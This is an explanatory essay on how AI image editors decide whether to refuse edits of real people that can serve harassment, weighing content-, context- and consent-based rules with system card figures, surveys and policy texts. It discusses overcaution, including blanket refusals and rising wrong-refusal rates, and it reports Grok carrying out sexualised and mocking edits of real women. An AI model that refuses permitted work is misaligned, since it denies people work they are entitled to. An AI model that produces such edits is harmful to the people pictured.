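# Refusal policies for image edits that look harmless but work as harassment

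## How an ordinary image edit can become harassment

An image editor is an AI system that takes a photo and a written instruction and returns a changed photo. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, each include one. People often use these tools for routine edits, such as brightening a holiday picture or removing a passer-by from the background. The companies also forbid certain results outright, especially sexual images of children.

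An image editor can make a stranger heavier, remove a woman's headscarf or add tears to a face, and the resulting picture may break no rule. Yet someone can use it to humiliate the *target*, the real person in the edited photo, who bears the harm. The picture may be one of hundreds in a *pile-on*, where many people attack one target at once, often with messages that are mild on their own. Whether the edit is harassment depends on the events around it, but the image editor usually has to accept or refuse the request before most of them have happened.

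### What happens to a request

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, tested four image editing systems on safe and unsafe photos. A "system" here means the whole deployed pipeline: the image model, any safety filters, and the software that passes requests along. The system can return an edited picture, refuse the request, or fail for a technical reason such as a timeout. Technical failures are not evidence about safety.

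The order of steps in ChatGPT's editor appears in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a document on the model's risks and safeguards. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

1. The user uploads a photo and types an instruction.
2. A language model compares the request with OpenAI's policy. If it finds a violation, the user gets a refusal and the image model never receives the request.
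3. A second model, which OpenAI has trained to reason about its policies and about the intent behind a prompt, examines the photo and the words together, partly to catch malicious edits. It can stop the process too.
4. The image model makes the picture.
5. The model from step 3 examines the finished picture before the user does, and can block it.
6. The user gets the picture or a refusal.

Image systems can also decline requests in softer ways. In the version that OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes, the chat model is the first safeguard and can decline by not calling the image tool. A later version has a slower "thinking" mode, which OpenAI trained to turn a bad request into a harmless picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that when prompts were deliberately provocative, 22.0% of the images made in the ordinary mode broke policy, compared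 with 6.7% in thinking mode.

In the same test, the ordinary mode produced 685 images that broke policy. The check on the picture caught 598 of them and the check on the prompt caught 529. Together they caught 658, so even among these plain violations, the prompt check caught 60 that the picture check missed.

Some editors have no checks. Yang and colleagues ran one of Alibaba's Qwen models on their own hardware rather than through the company's online service, and it carried out all 5,940 of their test requests.

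Where these checks exist, they use different information. A check on the instruction uses the user's words. A check on the input also uses the photo, which shows the person's apparent age, clothes and setting, and may show a famous face. A check on the output adds the edited image. None of them can account for the caption the user writes later, or for whether the picture is going to a spouse or to a hostile crowd. The blocking steps in OpenAI's account work on one request, so they also miss the other versions of the same photo that other people are making, some of them with another company's product.

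Even an editor that has the photo may give it little weight. Yang and colleagues found that Gemini and OpenAI's editor blocked 87.1% and 81.6% of requests worded to ask for something harmful. When the photo was the problem (a violent scene, for example) and the instruction was neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4%. The models in that test are older than Images 2.5, and OpenAI now describes a joint check of photo and words, so the gap may have narrowed. But a harassing edit can combine an innocent photo with a neutral instruction, which leaves little for either kind of check to detect.

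On most services, a person makes the picture in private and posts it elsewhere afterwards. On X, Grok answers requests inside public threads, so making the picture also publishes it, and the conversation that led to the request is visible. In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) studied sexualised edits on X. They analysed whole conversations because Grok's reply alone was often not enough to establish the harm. Many of the requested changes were small and looked innocuous in isolation.

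### Three kinds of rule and two kinds of error

A company can base its rules for such edits on content, context, or consent. A *content-based rule*, such as "No nudity," allows or refuses an edit based on what the finished picture shows, regardless of who asks or who is in it. Under a *context-based rule*, the decision also depends on who is in the picture, who asks, why, and where the picture will go. An example is "No edits meant to mock a private individual," where a private individual is someone without public office or a large audience. Under a *consent rule*, the decision depends on whether the person in the photo agreed to the edit, whatever the motive.

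Judging an edit by consent can give a different answer from judging it by other context. A consent rule would reject an affectionate birthday joke if nobody asked the birthday girl, but allow a cruel-looking picture if its subject wanted it.

Consent is also hard to verify. Fontana and colleagues had the full public thread and still could not establish who a requester was or whether the person in the photo had agreed. They used the requester's grammar as a proxy, which they treat as rough because anyone can type "me". Of 1,526 conversations in which Grok made a sexualised image on request, 57 had a requester who wrote as the person in the photo and 1,469 had one who wrote about somebody else.

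The contrast between content and context comes from research on social media. Robyn Caplan's 2018 report for the research institute Data & Society, *Content or Context Moderation?*, draws on interviews with people at ten major platforms and divides their moderation into three styles. At "artisanal" companies such as Vimeo and Patreon, a small in-house team reviews cases by hand, and the people who write the policy work alongside those who apply it. "Community-reliant" platforms such as Reddit and Wikimedia have a small central policy team and many volunteers, who set norms for their own parts of the site. "Industrial" companies such as Facebook and Google turn their values into operational rules, automate heavily, and separate the people who write policy from those who enforce it.

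Each style of moderation strikes a different balance between judging a post in its context and treating similar posts alike. *Content or context moderation?* explains that large companies want rules that users can understand and employees can apply, which is a good reason for consistency. But hate speech, for instance, takes different forms in different regions and political circumstances, so a uniform rule will misjudge some of it.

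An image editor faces harder constraints than any of the ten platforms Caplan discussed, which moderate posts. It works at industrial scale and has to answer while the user waits. A Reddit volunteer can read the thread, check what the poster wrote last week and remember that the person being discussed has had a bad month, while the editor often has only a photo and a few words of instruction.

Any rule will make two kinds of mistakes. A *wrong refusal* rejects a request that would have harmed nobody, and a *missed harm* is an edit that the system allowed and somebody then used to harass. Reducing one tends to increase the other. In its 2025 card, OpenAI reported tests on conversations that outside testers had designed to get round its safeguards. With filters alone, the system avoided output that broke policy in 95.5% of cases and avoided wrong refusals in 94.1%. When OpenAI also let the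 chat model decline requests, the first figure rose to 97.1% and the second fell to 85.6%. On prompts that reflected real-world use, the same change moved both figures by only 0.3 percentage points, so how much added caution increases wrong refusals depends a great deal on who is asking.

Those figures measure correctness against OpenAI's own policy. If the policy allows an edit and a bully then posts the result, the test counts the system's decision as correct, even though the target was harmed.

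### One instruction, four requesters

*Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), by Joanne Jang, who led work on model behaviour at OpenAI, lists "make this person heavier" among requests that the company's model used to refuse for lack of clear guidelines. Suppose four people each submit this instruction with a full-length photo of one clothed person against a plain wall. Each would get back a similar picture, with a fuller face, a thicker waist, everything else unchanged, and nothing sexual or violent in it.

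One user asks to look heavier in their own photo because a doctor has warned them that a new medicine often causes weight gain, and they want to see what that might look like. A content-based rule that permits changes of body shape would allow this edit, and so would a consent rule, provided the system believes the user is the person in the photo. Refusing would be wrong and faintly insulting.

A film make-up artist might also need a picture of an actor edited to look heavier, as a reference for building the padding. If the actor has the part, they have presumably agreed to look heavier in it. But if the production is still choosing its cast, the artist could be working from a publicity photo of someone who has never heard of the film. In that case, a strict consent rule forbids the edit because the actor has not agreed to anything, while a context-based rule allows it because the purpose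 is ordinary and the picture will stay in a workshop. It is hard to say whom the edit wrongs, although someone who thinks people should control their own likeness might still object.

A pupil has a classmate's photo and plans to post an edited version in the class group chat with a caption about school lunches. Much of the harm will come from the caption, which doesn't exist yet when the request arrives. A content-based rule can still stop the edit if the classmate looks young, because apparent age is visible in the photo. OpenAI launched its 2025 editor with a ban on editing realistic photos of children and built a classifier to detect them. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97% of the realistic children. About one in five of the images it flagged as realistic children were flagged wrongly, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children.

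The ban correctly refuses the pupil's request, but for a reason unrelated to bullying. It would also refuse a sixteen-year-old who takes the same medicine as the first requester and uploads their own photo, and it would not protect a classmate who looks twenty.

In the last case, a stranger finds a photo of a woman in the news who holds no office. Thousands of people are already mocking her looks, and the stranger wants to join in. The photo shows no sign of the mockery, so a content-based rule treats the request the same as the make-up artist's. A context-based rule would block it if the system had information about the mockery. Getting that information is technically possible, since ChatGPT's thinking mode can search the web, although OpenAI presents the search as a way to make better pictures. A consent rule blocks the request without that information because the woman never agreed to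 the edit, but it would also block a cartoonist who wanted to do the same to a prime minister.

Honest statements of purpose would distinguish the four requesters, but the stranger can type "for a film" as easily as the make-up artist can. If the system goes only by the finished picture, and the classmate looks adult, it must give all four the same answer. Allowing the edit lets two harmful requests through, while refusing it wrongly turns away two legitimate requesters. Which is worse depends on how common each kind of requester is and how much each mistake harms the person affected, and a made-up example cannot establish either.

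In March 2025, a "chubby filter" that made people look heavier drew millions of views on TikTok. The New Daily's *‘Fat-shaming’: TikTok filter sparks outrage and alarm* (2025) reported that many people applied it to themselves and joked about going to the gym. Some accounts applied it to people who had not consented, and one content creator reportedly left TikTok after relentless bullying about her weight. TikTok later confirmed to The Independent that the filter had been removed from CapCut, the video-editing app that had offered it. The removal ended the filter's harmless uses as well as the cruel ones.

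Critics had objected to the self-mocking clips too. One woman captioned her reply with a reminder that the joke was about the kind of body she lived in. Consent doesn't answer that complaint, because the people the clips hurt were not in them. But the complaint is about an insult to a whole group, which is a separate matter from harassment of a particular target.

Other edits raise the same difficulty. In a January 2026 WIRED article, *Grok Is Being Used to Mock and Strip Women in Hijabs and Saris*, Tenbarge described users asking Grok to put hijabs on women or take them off. CBS News reported that the White House posted an arrest photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong with tears added to her face. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes on its *Public Comments Portal* an AI video, made from a woman's news interview, that shows her giving health advice while eating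 junk food.

An image editor should be able to draw a headscarf, a few tears or a plate of junk food. When the photo shows a real person, should the decision to add these depend on what the edited picture shows, on who the person is and what the requester wants, or on whether the person agreed?

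## The case for judging what the picture shows

A company that judges edits by the finished picture can publish its rule before anyone makes a request. Under "no nudity", the make-up artist, the pupil and the stranger all get the same answer, and each can work it out in advance. Someone who thinks the rule is wrong can point to the line they object to. *Our approach to the Model Spec* makes this argument for OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. It says explicit rules give outsiders something concrete to examine and question. A company can also publish a context-based rule, but "no edits meant to mock a private individual" leaves users guessing what the system will count as evidence of mockery.

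A content-based rule is also easier to test. Staff can collect a few thousand pictures, label each one as allowed or forbidden, and count how often the system's decisions match the labels. OpenAI tested its child classifier in roughly this way, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented a test suite that measures how well the company's models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Under a context-based rule, the right label for a picture depends on who asked for it and what they meant to do with it. Testers usually have to make those facts up, so a system that does well in testing might still do badly with real bullies.

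People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). If the system judged one image in ten thousand wrongly, it would make 400,000 mistakes a week, too many for any company to investigate individually. Engineers can at least study a mistake about what a picture shows by looking at the picture, whereas they may never discover a mistake about somebody's motives.

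A system that judges motives also has little evidence to go on, often only a sentence or two of text. People who joke coarsely or write in their second language could easily look more hostile than a careful bully. If the system ignores motives, nobody gets worse service for sounding rude. Users do notice uneven treatment. One complained in a post on OpenAI's forum, *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT's image-generation tools almost useless*, that ChatGPT would refuse an ordinary edit moments after accepting a very similar one, though a single complaint doesn't show how often this happens.

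If a good enough reason can unlock an edit, people will learn which lies work. A content-based rule prevents this because the stated reason doesn't affect the decision. The drawback is that the make-up artist can't overturn a refusal by truthfully explaining why she wants the edit.

All of this applies to a very strict list of forbidden pictures as well as a very short one. The argument for a short list is that a company shouldn't decide which pictures are in good taste. Joanne Jang made this argument at length when OpenAI loosened its image rules in March 2025.

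### Joanne Jang's argument against blanket refusals

Jang published *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* the week OpenAI added GPT-4o image generation to ChatGPT. She described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm. For example, OpenAI had tried to block every image of a public figure with its earlier DALL·E models. It now allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to the same limits on sexual, violent and hateful material that applied to photos people uploaded.

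Part of her case is that staff at an AI company can't foresee most of what people will want to make. After each launch, she wrote, they discover uses that never occurred to them, so they should not be the "arbiters" of what people may create.

Jang's colleagues would catch themselves asking whether anyone really needed better memes, given that people could use them to hurt someone. Jang called that framing flawed because it makes people justify small everyday pleasures against a hypothetical worst case. The losses from refusing are also hard to see, since nobody can count the jokes and inventions that people never made.

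But the harm from allowing an edit can be just as hard for the company to see. In the system card it published that same week, OpenAI acknowledged that users might bully someone with its images in ways "that would only be apparent to the intended recipient". The benefits and harms also fall on different people, since the user gets the joke and the target may get only humiliation. Jang weighs everyday value against risk in the essay but says little about who gets the value and who bears the risk.

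Her best-known examples are two requests that the model used to refuse, "make this person heavier" and "make this person's eyes look more Asian". She thought the refusals had unintentionally implied that being heavy or looking Asian is offensive in itself. If an editor slimmed people on request but wouldn't make them heavier, a heavy person using it could fairly conclude that the company regarded bodies like theirs as an insult. Jang wrote that, to avoid this, the staff asked themselves whether their discomfort came from their own opinions and preferences or from a real potential for harm.

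But the argument works against only one kind of refusal. If a system turns down every request to make someone heavier, the only visible reason is the weight. If it turns down the pupil because the picture is for mocking a classmate, the reason is the mockery, and nobody has called heaviness offensive. So Jang's examples count against a *content-based* rule that treats a physical trait as objectionable, and much less against a context-based one. (A user who gets a bare refusal may not know which reason applied, so a company that refused for the second reason would have to say so.)

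Jang's standard was preventing "real-world harm", and a picture alone often can't show whether harm will follow, so she wasn't defending a purely content-based rule. She wanted to keep educational and cultural uses of swastikas while the company worked on technical ways to recognise harmful ones. Her essay supports the content-based view mainly by arguing that a company should be slow to ban a picture on the grounds that its employees dislike it.

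### The opt-out list and the rules for minors

Jang wanted the same policy to apply to everyone regardless of status. If public figures got special treatment, someone at OpenAI would have to decide who was important enough to count as one. The company instead offered an opt-out list, which she described as open to anyone its models can depict. People who object can ask to be added, and the models can still depict anyone who isn't on the list.

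In effect, this is a consent rule that assumes people agree unless they opt out. It spares the company from ranking people by fame and lets people refuse without giving a reason. But it leaves the work to the person depicted, who has to know that the list exists. In a commentary published two weeks later, the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) noted a flood of images of public figures and said that politicians seemed either to have decided against opting out or not to know that they could.

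The opt-out list offers much less to a private individual. OpenAI needs it because its model can draw famous people from their names alone. When a stranger uploads a photo of a woman the model could not draw from her name, the photo supplies her face. OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) offers the opt-out form to "public figures", and the system card describes it the same way. A reader commenting on Jang's essay asked her about opt-outs for "normal" figures, which is the question that matters most for the edits discussed here.

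For children, Jang took the opposite approach. She wrote that whenever a decision involved younger users, OpenAI "decided to play it safe". The launch ban on editing realistic photos of children went further by protecting the children pictured, regardless of who requested the edit. The ban certainly blocked many harmless family edits, which are real losses by her essay's own reasoning, but OpenAI accepted them because the people at risk were young. A company that has accepted that trade for one group of vulnerable targets needs a reason not to extend it to others. The obvious reason is practical, because a classifier can estimate age from a face but can't detect that someone is the target of a pile-on.

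### What OpenAI has changed since

Jang expected some people to think the new policy lowered safety standards, and some did. TechCrunch's headline was *OpenAI peels back ChatGPT's safeguards around image creation*. The company's changes since then have not all gone in the same direction.

In July 2025, four months after the essay, OpenAI's guidance on images and videos barred users from editing a picture of any real individual "without their explicit consent". Read literally, that forbids removing a passer-by from a holiday photo unless the passer-by agrees, which is far stricter than the refusals Jang had criticised. Probably no one expected the editor to apply this rule, and the safeguards that OpenAI describes for its 2026 image models include no step to check whether a person has consented.

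OpenAI's general *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, now have a narrower clause that bans using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". That covers an edit that removes a woman's headscarf, if people might take the result for a real photograph. It doesn't obviously cover the same edit posted with a laughing caption and an AI label, because the clause protects people against being misrepresented, and a pile-on can happen without anyone being deceived.

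OpenAI tried different defaults in Sora, its video generator. According to the *Sora 2* system card, the company restricted uploads of photos showing realistic people at launch. But it again relied on an opt-out for celebrities, which Tom's Guide judged to have backfired in *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes*. In October 2025, after complaints from studios, unions and talent agencies, the company announced new policies, MPR News (2025) reported. Users had recreated entertainers including Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur and Robin Williams, who were dead and could not opt out themselves.

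OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes how, by March 2026, Sora users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people pictured had agreed. This requirement may lead an honest user to ask a friend first, and it gives the company clear grounds for acting against someone who lied. But the system still relies on the user's word, so a user can get around it by lying, just as they could under a rule about purpose.

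The checks on still images have changed too. OpenAI examines the photo and the instruction together. It also says it has studied how harm arises when people use its product, and now evaluates images more by the real risk of a harmful result than by matching them to a list of categories. OpenAI has to enforce its policy in practice, and it has moved some way from a plain content-based rule.

The published results give little evidence about whether judging what the picture shows helps with harassment. On prompts designed to produce abusive images, the more precise of the two Images 2.5 models let 1.69% through to the user, against 2.54% for the previous version. Those percentages fit a set of 118 prompts, which would make the difference a single picture. Like OpenAI's earlier tests, this test counts only breaches of the company's own policy.

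The same document lists religious satire among the things OpenAI's safeguards should protect against. That is hard to reconcile with Jang's wish to keep employees from deciding what people may create. But none of these documents puts "make this person heavier" back on a list of forbidden edits for adults.

### What the published rules turn on

The rules of OpenAI and its competitors contain more than a list of forbidden pictures. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery, and Search Engine Journal's summary of the policy includes harassment among the prohibited uses. According to a help page about the policy, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to look for privacy violations, including the use of someone's image without their consent. The acceptable use policy on xAI's site, which now carries the name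 SpaceXSI, has several clauses about real people's likenesses. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such documents, dates that policy to 14 August 2026.

The table sorts the clauses relevant to edited pictures of real people. The last column is a judgement about what a model could work out from the photo, the instruction and the finished image.

| Turns on | Company | What the clause forbids | Can a model tell at the moment of request? |
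|---|---|---|---|
| Depiction | OpenAI | Child sexual abuse material, AI-generated or not | Usually, from the image |
| Depiction | SpaceXSI (xAI) | Undressing a real person, or altering their image to show them in an intimate or sexual context | Usually, from the photo and the result |
| Depiction | SpaceXSI (xAI) | Showing a person in a defamatory way or a false light | Only if it knows the facts about that person |
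| Target | OpenAI | Shaming or stigmatising the body type or appearance of minors | It can estimate age; the shaming may come later, in a caption |
| Purpose | OpenAI | Threats, intimidation, harassment or defamation | Only if the words or the picture give it away |
| Purpose | Google | Harassment | Only if the words or the picture give it away |
| Purpose | SpaceXSI (xAI) | Deceptively impersonating a real person | Rarely, since the deceiving happens afterwards |
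| Consent | OpenAI | Using a likeness without consent in ways that could confuse authenticity | It can judge realism but not consent |
| Consent | Google | Using someone's image without their consent | No |
| Consent | OpenAI and Google | Non-consensual intimate imagery | It can judge intimacy but not consent |

All three companies' written policies already forbid some of what the pupil and the stranger want to do, and OpenAI's and Google's explicitly name harassment. But these clauses set conditions for the user, and a company can enforce them after the fact, when someone complains or a reviewer notices a pattern. OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access, and it lets them appeal.

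This suggests a more careful version of the content-based view. A company could forbid harassment in its terms and punish people it catches, but still have the model refuse requests based only on what the picture shows. The view would then apply only to what the model refuses when asked, and people could hold it without claiming that harassment is fine when the image looks harmless.

The last row of the table shows another way to handle a condition that the model can't check. A system can't tell whether a naked person agreed to an edit, so the company can refuse to make intimate pictures of real people at all. This replaces the consent clause with a rule about what the picture shows, which the system can enforce. A few consenting adults can't get the edits they want, but most people would accept that because of the harm the rule prevents. Doing the same for weight would mean refusing everyone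 who wants to see a real person made heavier, including the patient looking at their own photo. The method works where nearly all the unwanted edits look alike and few people have a good reason to request them.

### Cruel uses of permitted pictures

The main objection to content-based rules is that a list of forbidden pictures allows every edit that is cruel only because of how it is used. Suppose a man asks for the background of his former partner's photo to be changed to a particular terraced house with a green door. She moved into that house last week and has told almost nobody. He sends her the edited photo with no message. It shows only a woman standing outside a house, so no sensible list would forbid it.

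More accurate classifiers wouldn't help with this, because the system has applied the rule correctly. In the 2025 system card, OpenAI admitted that the line between bullying and self-deprecating humour is hard to draw, and said it was choosing to be more permissive in such cases, partly to learn from real use. That may well be reasonable when most people asking are joking about themselves, but it means OpenAI will learn partly from cases that harm people who never used the product.

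A content-based rule treats all requesters alike, but the edits it permits can put some of the people in the photos at more risk than others. A woman who wears a headscarf in a place where strangers mock her for it has more to fear from a permitted edit than a woman who doesn't wear one.

One reply is that platforms and courts should handle these cases. A platform can see the caption, the thread and other posts about the same person. A court can hear from both sides and find out what the man with the green door was doing. The editor has none of this information, so it would have to guess, with all the problems of judging motives from a sentence of text. On this view, the editor is more like a printer than a publisher, and whoever sends a cruel picture is responsible for it.

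This is a strong reply, but it means accepting that refusals won't prevent this kind of harassment. Somebody has to act after the picture has gone out, when the target and perhaps thousands of others have already seen it. The reply also depends on those other institutions doing their part. Google has a complaint process for people whose likeness someone has used, but it doesn't accept removal requests there, or complaints about images made with other companies' tools. A target with pictures from three different editors would have to write to several places. The division of labour is also harder to defend when one company runs both the editor and the platform, as xAI does with Grok and X.

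Companies that make image generators can help the platforms by marking the pictures their tools produce. OpenAI attaches an invisible watermark and metadata about a picture's origin. These marks are useful when people mistake a fake for a real photograph, but much less useful when everybody laughing at the picture knows it's fake.

The other reply is that a company can add to its list of banned content when a new form of abuse appears. An earlier version of xAI's policy banned depicting people "in a pornographic manner" and had a general clause about privacy. The current one also names undressing, sexual alteration, deceptive impersonation and false light. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that in January 2026 xAI blocked Grok's account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. Each addition keeps the advantages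 of a content-based rule, because people can read it in advance and it applies to everyone.

A company that keeps adding to its list of prohibited edits will usually be late, because it learns what to add from people the list has already failed to protect. It also can't get far ahead of bullies by guessing, because almost any visible trait, such as a headscarf, a bald patch or a plate of junk food, can be used to mock someone, depending on who the person is.

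Anyone who accepts Jang's argument faces a worse difficulty. To put headscarves or extra weight on the list, employees have to decide which traits are humiliating, and that is the judgement she didn't want them to make. A ban on making people heavier would also bring back the refusal she thought insulting.

The company could narrow the entry to forbid making someone heavier unless the photo is of the user or the picture is for a film, but the system can't tell from the finished image whether either exception applies.

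## The case for judging who is targeted, why, and whether they agreed

To apply either exception, the system would need to know who is in the photo and what the picture is for. People who favour context-based rules think a company should start with those facts, because harassment is something one person does to another. A picture can be part of it without containing anything objectionable, just as a phone call can.

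Suppose a man uses an image editor to put his brother in a clown costume and posts the result in the family chat, and the brother makes it his profile picture. A colleague who resents the brother could make the same edit from the same photo and send it round the office on the morning the brother starts as manager. A rule based only on the content of the edit would have to allow both requests or refuse both.

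Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, give the example of an AI-made video of you dancing. A friend might send it to a group chat you belong to or post it publicly, or the maker might be a stranger. The 315 US respondents to their survey strongly opposed anyone making such fakes of them without consent, and opposed sharing even more. Their attitudes also varied with their relationship to the maker. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *It's still abuse*, surveyed 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US about sexual deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people. Respondents condemned them, but thought it worse to target a partner than a celebrity, and worse to make a fake for distribution than for private use. However, respondents in both surveys were given the facts of each case, which an image editor usually doesn't have.

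### Contextual integrity and a stranger's photo

Helen Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) offers a way to describe how such cases differ. Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, built her theory of *contextual integrity* to explain why people object when information about them turns up in the wrong place, even if it was never secret. She takes privacy to mean that information moves in ways that suit the setting it came from. For example, a patient's symptoms can properly go to a doctor but not to a prospective employer.

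Describing one of these movements of information takes five details: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it moves. The terms might be that the person consents, that the recipient keeps a confidence, or that a law requires disclosure. A change in any of the five can turn an acceptable movement into a violation. Nissenbaum gives the example of a video camera in a public place. The people it films can't see who is watching the screen, whereas they could see the passers-by who, as the camera's defenders point out, can also see them.

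Suppose a woman posts a photo of herself at a cousin's wedding. A stranger uses an image editor to remove her headscarf and posts the result in a thread where people are already mocking her.

| Detail | Her post | The stranger's edit |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The woman, as a wedding guest | The woman, as someone to laugh at |
| Sender | The woman | Somebody she has never met |
| Recipient | Friends, relatives and other followers | People who are mocking her |
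| Type of information | What she wore to a wedding | An invented view of her with her hair uncovered |
| Terms | Followers may look and comment | None that she set |

"She put it online herself" is a poor defence because she posted the photo to certain people on certain terms, and the stranger who edited it ignored both.

The fourth row fits the theory least well, because the picture of her hair is a guess by the image model. Nissenbaum discusses new facts that people derive from old ones, and asks whether the norms for the original information still protect it enough. An edit goes further, since it may produce something false. She also says she is increasingly persuaded by a colleague, Anupam Datta, who wants to add *use* as another detail. That would help here, since the woman might not mind who saves her photo as long as nobody edits it this way. *Technology as uncharted territory* (2024)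 similarly extends contextual integrity, arguing that AI systems can also breach a setting's best practices and established procedures. For example, a newspaper may crop a news photo but shouldn't add tears to it.

An unfamiliar use of a photo isn't automatically wrong. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of settled norms, then compares them with the new practice by considering the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Those purposes can outweigh a person's wishes, as when doctors report a contagious disease. By the same reasoning, a prime minister can't veto cartoons, because democratic politics depends on people's freedom to mock the powerful. This test also supports the film make-up artist, since an actor's publicity photo exists partly to help people in the film business imagine the actor in a role.

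A presumption in favour of settled norms can fail badly among teenagers. If everyone in the class chat mocks everyone else's photos, the pupil's edit fits the local norm. Nissenbaum admits that some practices may have become settled because they suit the powerful, and relies on the later comparison to expose them. An image editor would have to make that comparison for a class it has no information about.

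The theory also needs all five details. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin as evidence that people can interpret a practice differently when its description omits some of them. The request "Make this person heavier" omits nearly all of them. She allows shortcuts when the setting supplies the missing details, so an app for friends might reasonably rely on the subject's consent alone. A film studio could make similar assumptions about an image editor that only its staff use, but OpenAI can't make them about ChatGPT.

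### What a model could find out

Some people reveal their purpose in the request, for example by asking for a picture that will make an ex-girlfriend cry. Most do not. Fontana and colleagues tested how well a large open model, Qwen3.5, could spot sexualised edits of real people in Grok conversations, using the words and any pictures still online. The model flagged 2,643 conversations as ones where a user had asked for such an edit and Grok had complied. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, so about four in ten flags were wrong. The researchers had wanted a sensitive first pass, and a stricter setting might have raised fewer false alarms. Mockery would probably be harder to detect than sexualisation, which is often visible in the finished picture, and the model usually had access to that picture.

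A photo is better evidence of some things than of others. In the same research, the model counted the targets correctly in 96% of the conversations checked, but identified a target's public role (celebrity, politician, private individual and so on) only 52% of the time. Two human annotators also found this difficult. Their agreement score was 0.441, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The model couldn't search the web, and doing so would have helped it recognise politicians and actors. Age is easier to judge, as OpenAI's child classifier shows. A screenshot showing somebody else's username suggests that the photo came from that person's post, though they might be a friend and the edit a friendly joke.

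Earlier messages can contain context that the latest request leaves out. One user, for example, asked Grok to put a different outfit on a public figure by referring to a previous request. The human annotators disagreed partly because images were missing and context was limited. A company can easily give its model the earlier messages, but a user in a private chat can simply start a new conversation and leave out the spiteful part.

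An account's history is more promising. The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users, and the 170 with more than one case accounted for 56.2% of the total. Stopping each user after one case would have prevented 687 of the sampled cases (45%). The true benefit could be larger, because the researchers saw only a sample of conversations and some apparent first-timers had probably done it before. It could also be smaller, because people can open new accounts. History is least useful in a pile-on, where a hundred people with clean records may each make one picture.

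It also matters whether the picture will appear in public under the target's name. On X, this is certain, and the picture sometimes appears directly beneath the target's own post. An editor in a private app has no way to detect this unless the user mentions it. It could check for a related sign, such as many accounts uploading the same woman's photo on the same afternoon, but that could indicate either a pile-on or ordinary interest in someone who has just won an Olympic medal.

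### Lies and sincere excuses

People can lie about why they want an edit, but a company can limit the effect of those lies by counting stated reasons only against the requester. It would refuse a pupil who says the picture is for humiliating a classmate, but saying "for a film" would not change its decision. However, judging purpose this way catches only people who admit a cruel one.

Others sincerely believe they mean no harm. Hedrih (2026), in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*, describes a survey by Rebecca Umbach and colleagues, apparently of the same 7,231 people that Henry's team studied. Respondents who had shared fake sexual images without permission most often said they did it for fun or as a joke. Those who had made them most often said they wanted to experiment with the technology or show off. Only 26% of the sharers and 22% of the makers said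 they wanted to destroy the target's reputation.

Even a system with perfect access to what these people thought they were doing would have found that kind of malice in only about a quarter of them. Some respondents may have understated their malice, and people who mock a stranger's weight may have different motives from people who make sexual images. Still, people easily believe that they were only joking, and those in a pile-on can also tell themselves that the target deserves it.

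Defenders of a purpose test can reply that purpose may be judged by what a person can foresee rather than by his private feelings. Someone who posts an altered picture of a woman to a crowd that is mocking her can foresee what the crowd will do with it, even if he tells himself he means no harm. People ordinarily judge each other this way, but a system can do so only if it has information about the crowd.

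A company can also get evidence of a user's purpose by asking them to reconsider. In *Comment on Meta's Oversight Board on Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation*, written for the Integrity Institute, Skeadas, Amos and colleagues recommend such prompts for platforms. The institute's members include people who have run moderation at major platforms. They report that when Instagram sent about a million of these prompts in one week, users deleted or changed their content half the time. They also argue that an account that posts after a warning has demonstrated intent. An image editor could show a similar message before altering a stranger's body in a photo. People who were joking thoughtlessly might stop, and the company would have a clearer case against those who continued.

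### Replacing motive with consent

Many campaigners against sexual image abuse think motive is the wrong thing to investigate. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, writes in a guide to legislation that disclosing someone's intimate images can cause devastating harm whatever the motive. Ms. Magazine's *We Have to Stop Calling it ‘Revenge Porn’* (2024) argues on similar grounds that US states should stop requiring proof of intent to harm.

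A motive test also gives the target more to prove. Baroness Charlotte Owen, a British peer who introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes, told UKTN (2024) that a woman she had worked with had to go back through old messages to show that she hadn't consented and that the person responsible knew how much he was hurting her.

The British government changed its mind about whether a sexual deepfake offence should depend on the maker's motive. An earlier proposal, in a document on the UK Parliament website, covered people who made a sexual deepfake without consent either for sexual gratification or with intent to "humiliate, alarm or distress" the person shown. Someone who made one as a joke could have argued that they had neither motive. A minister later promised, in a speech in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, an offence based on the absence of consent, or of a reasonable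 belief in it, with no further test of intent.

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works on video and other media evidence, applies the same reasoning to platforms. In its comment on the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026) page, WITNESS warns that "it's a joke" gives perpetrators deniability and shifts the burden onto victims. It wants platforms to presume that realistic AI-made sexual content showing an identifiable person is non-consensual, unless someone can verify that the person agreed. According to WITNESS's *Consent at the Centre*, the Oversight Board largely accepted that presumption in June 2026.

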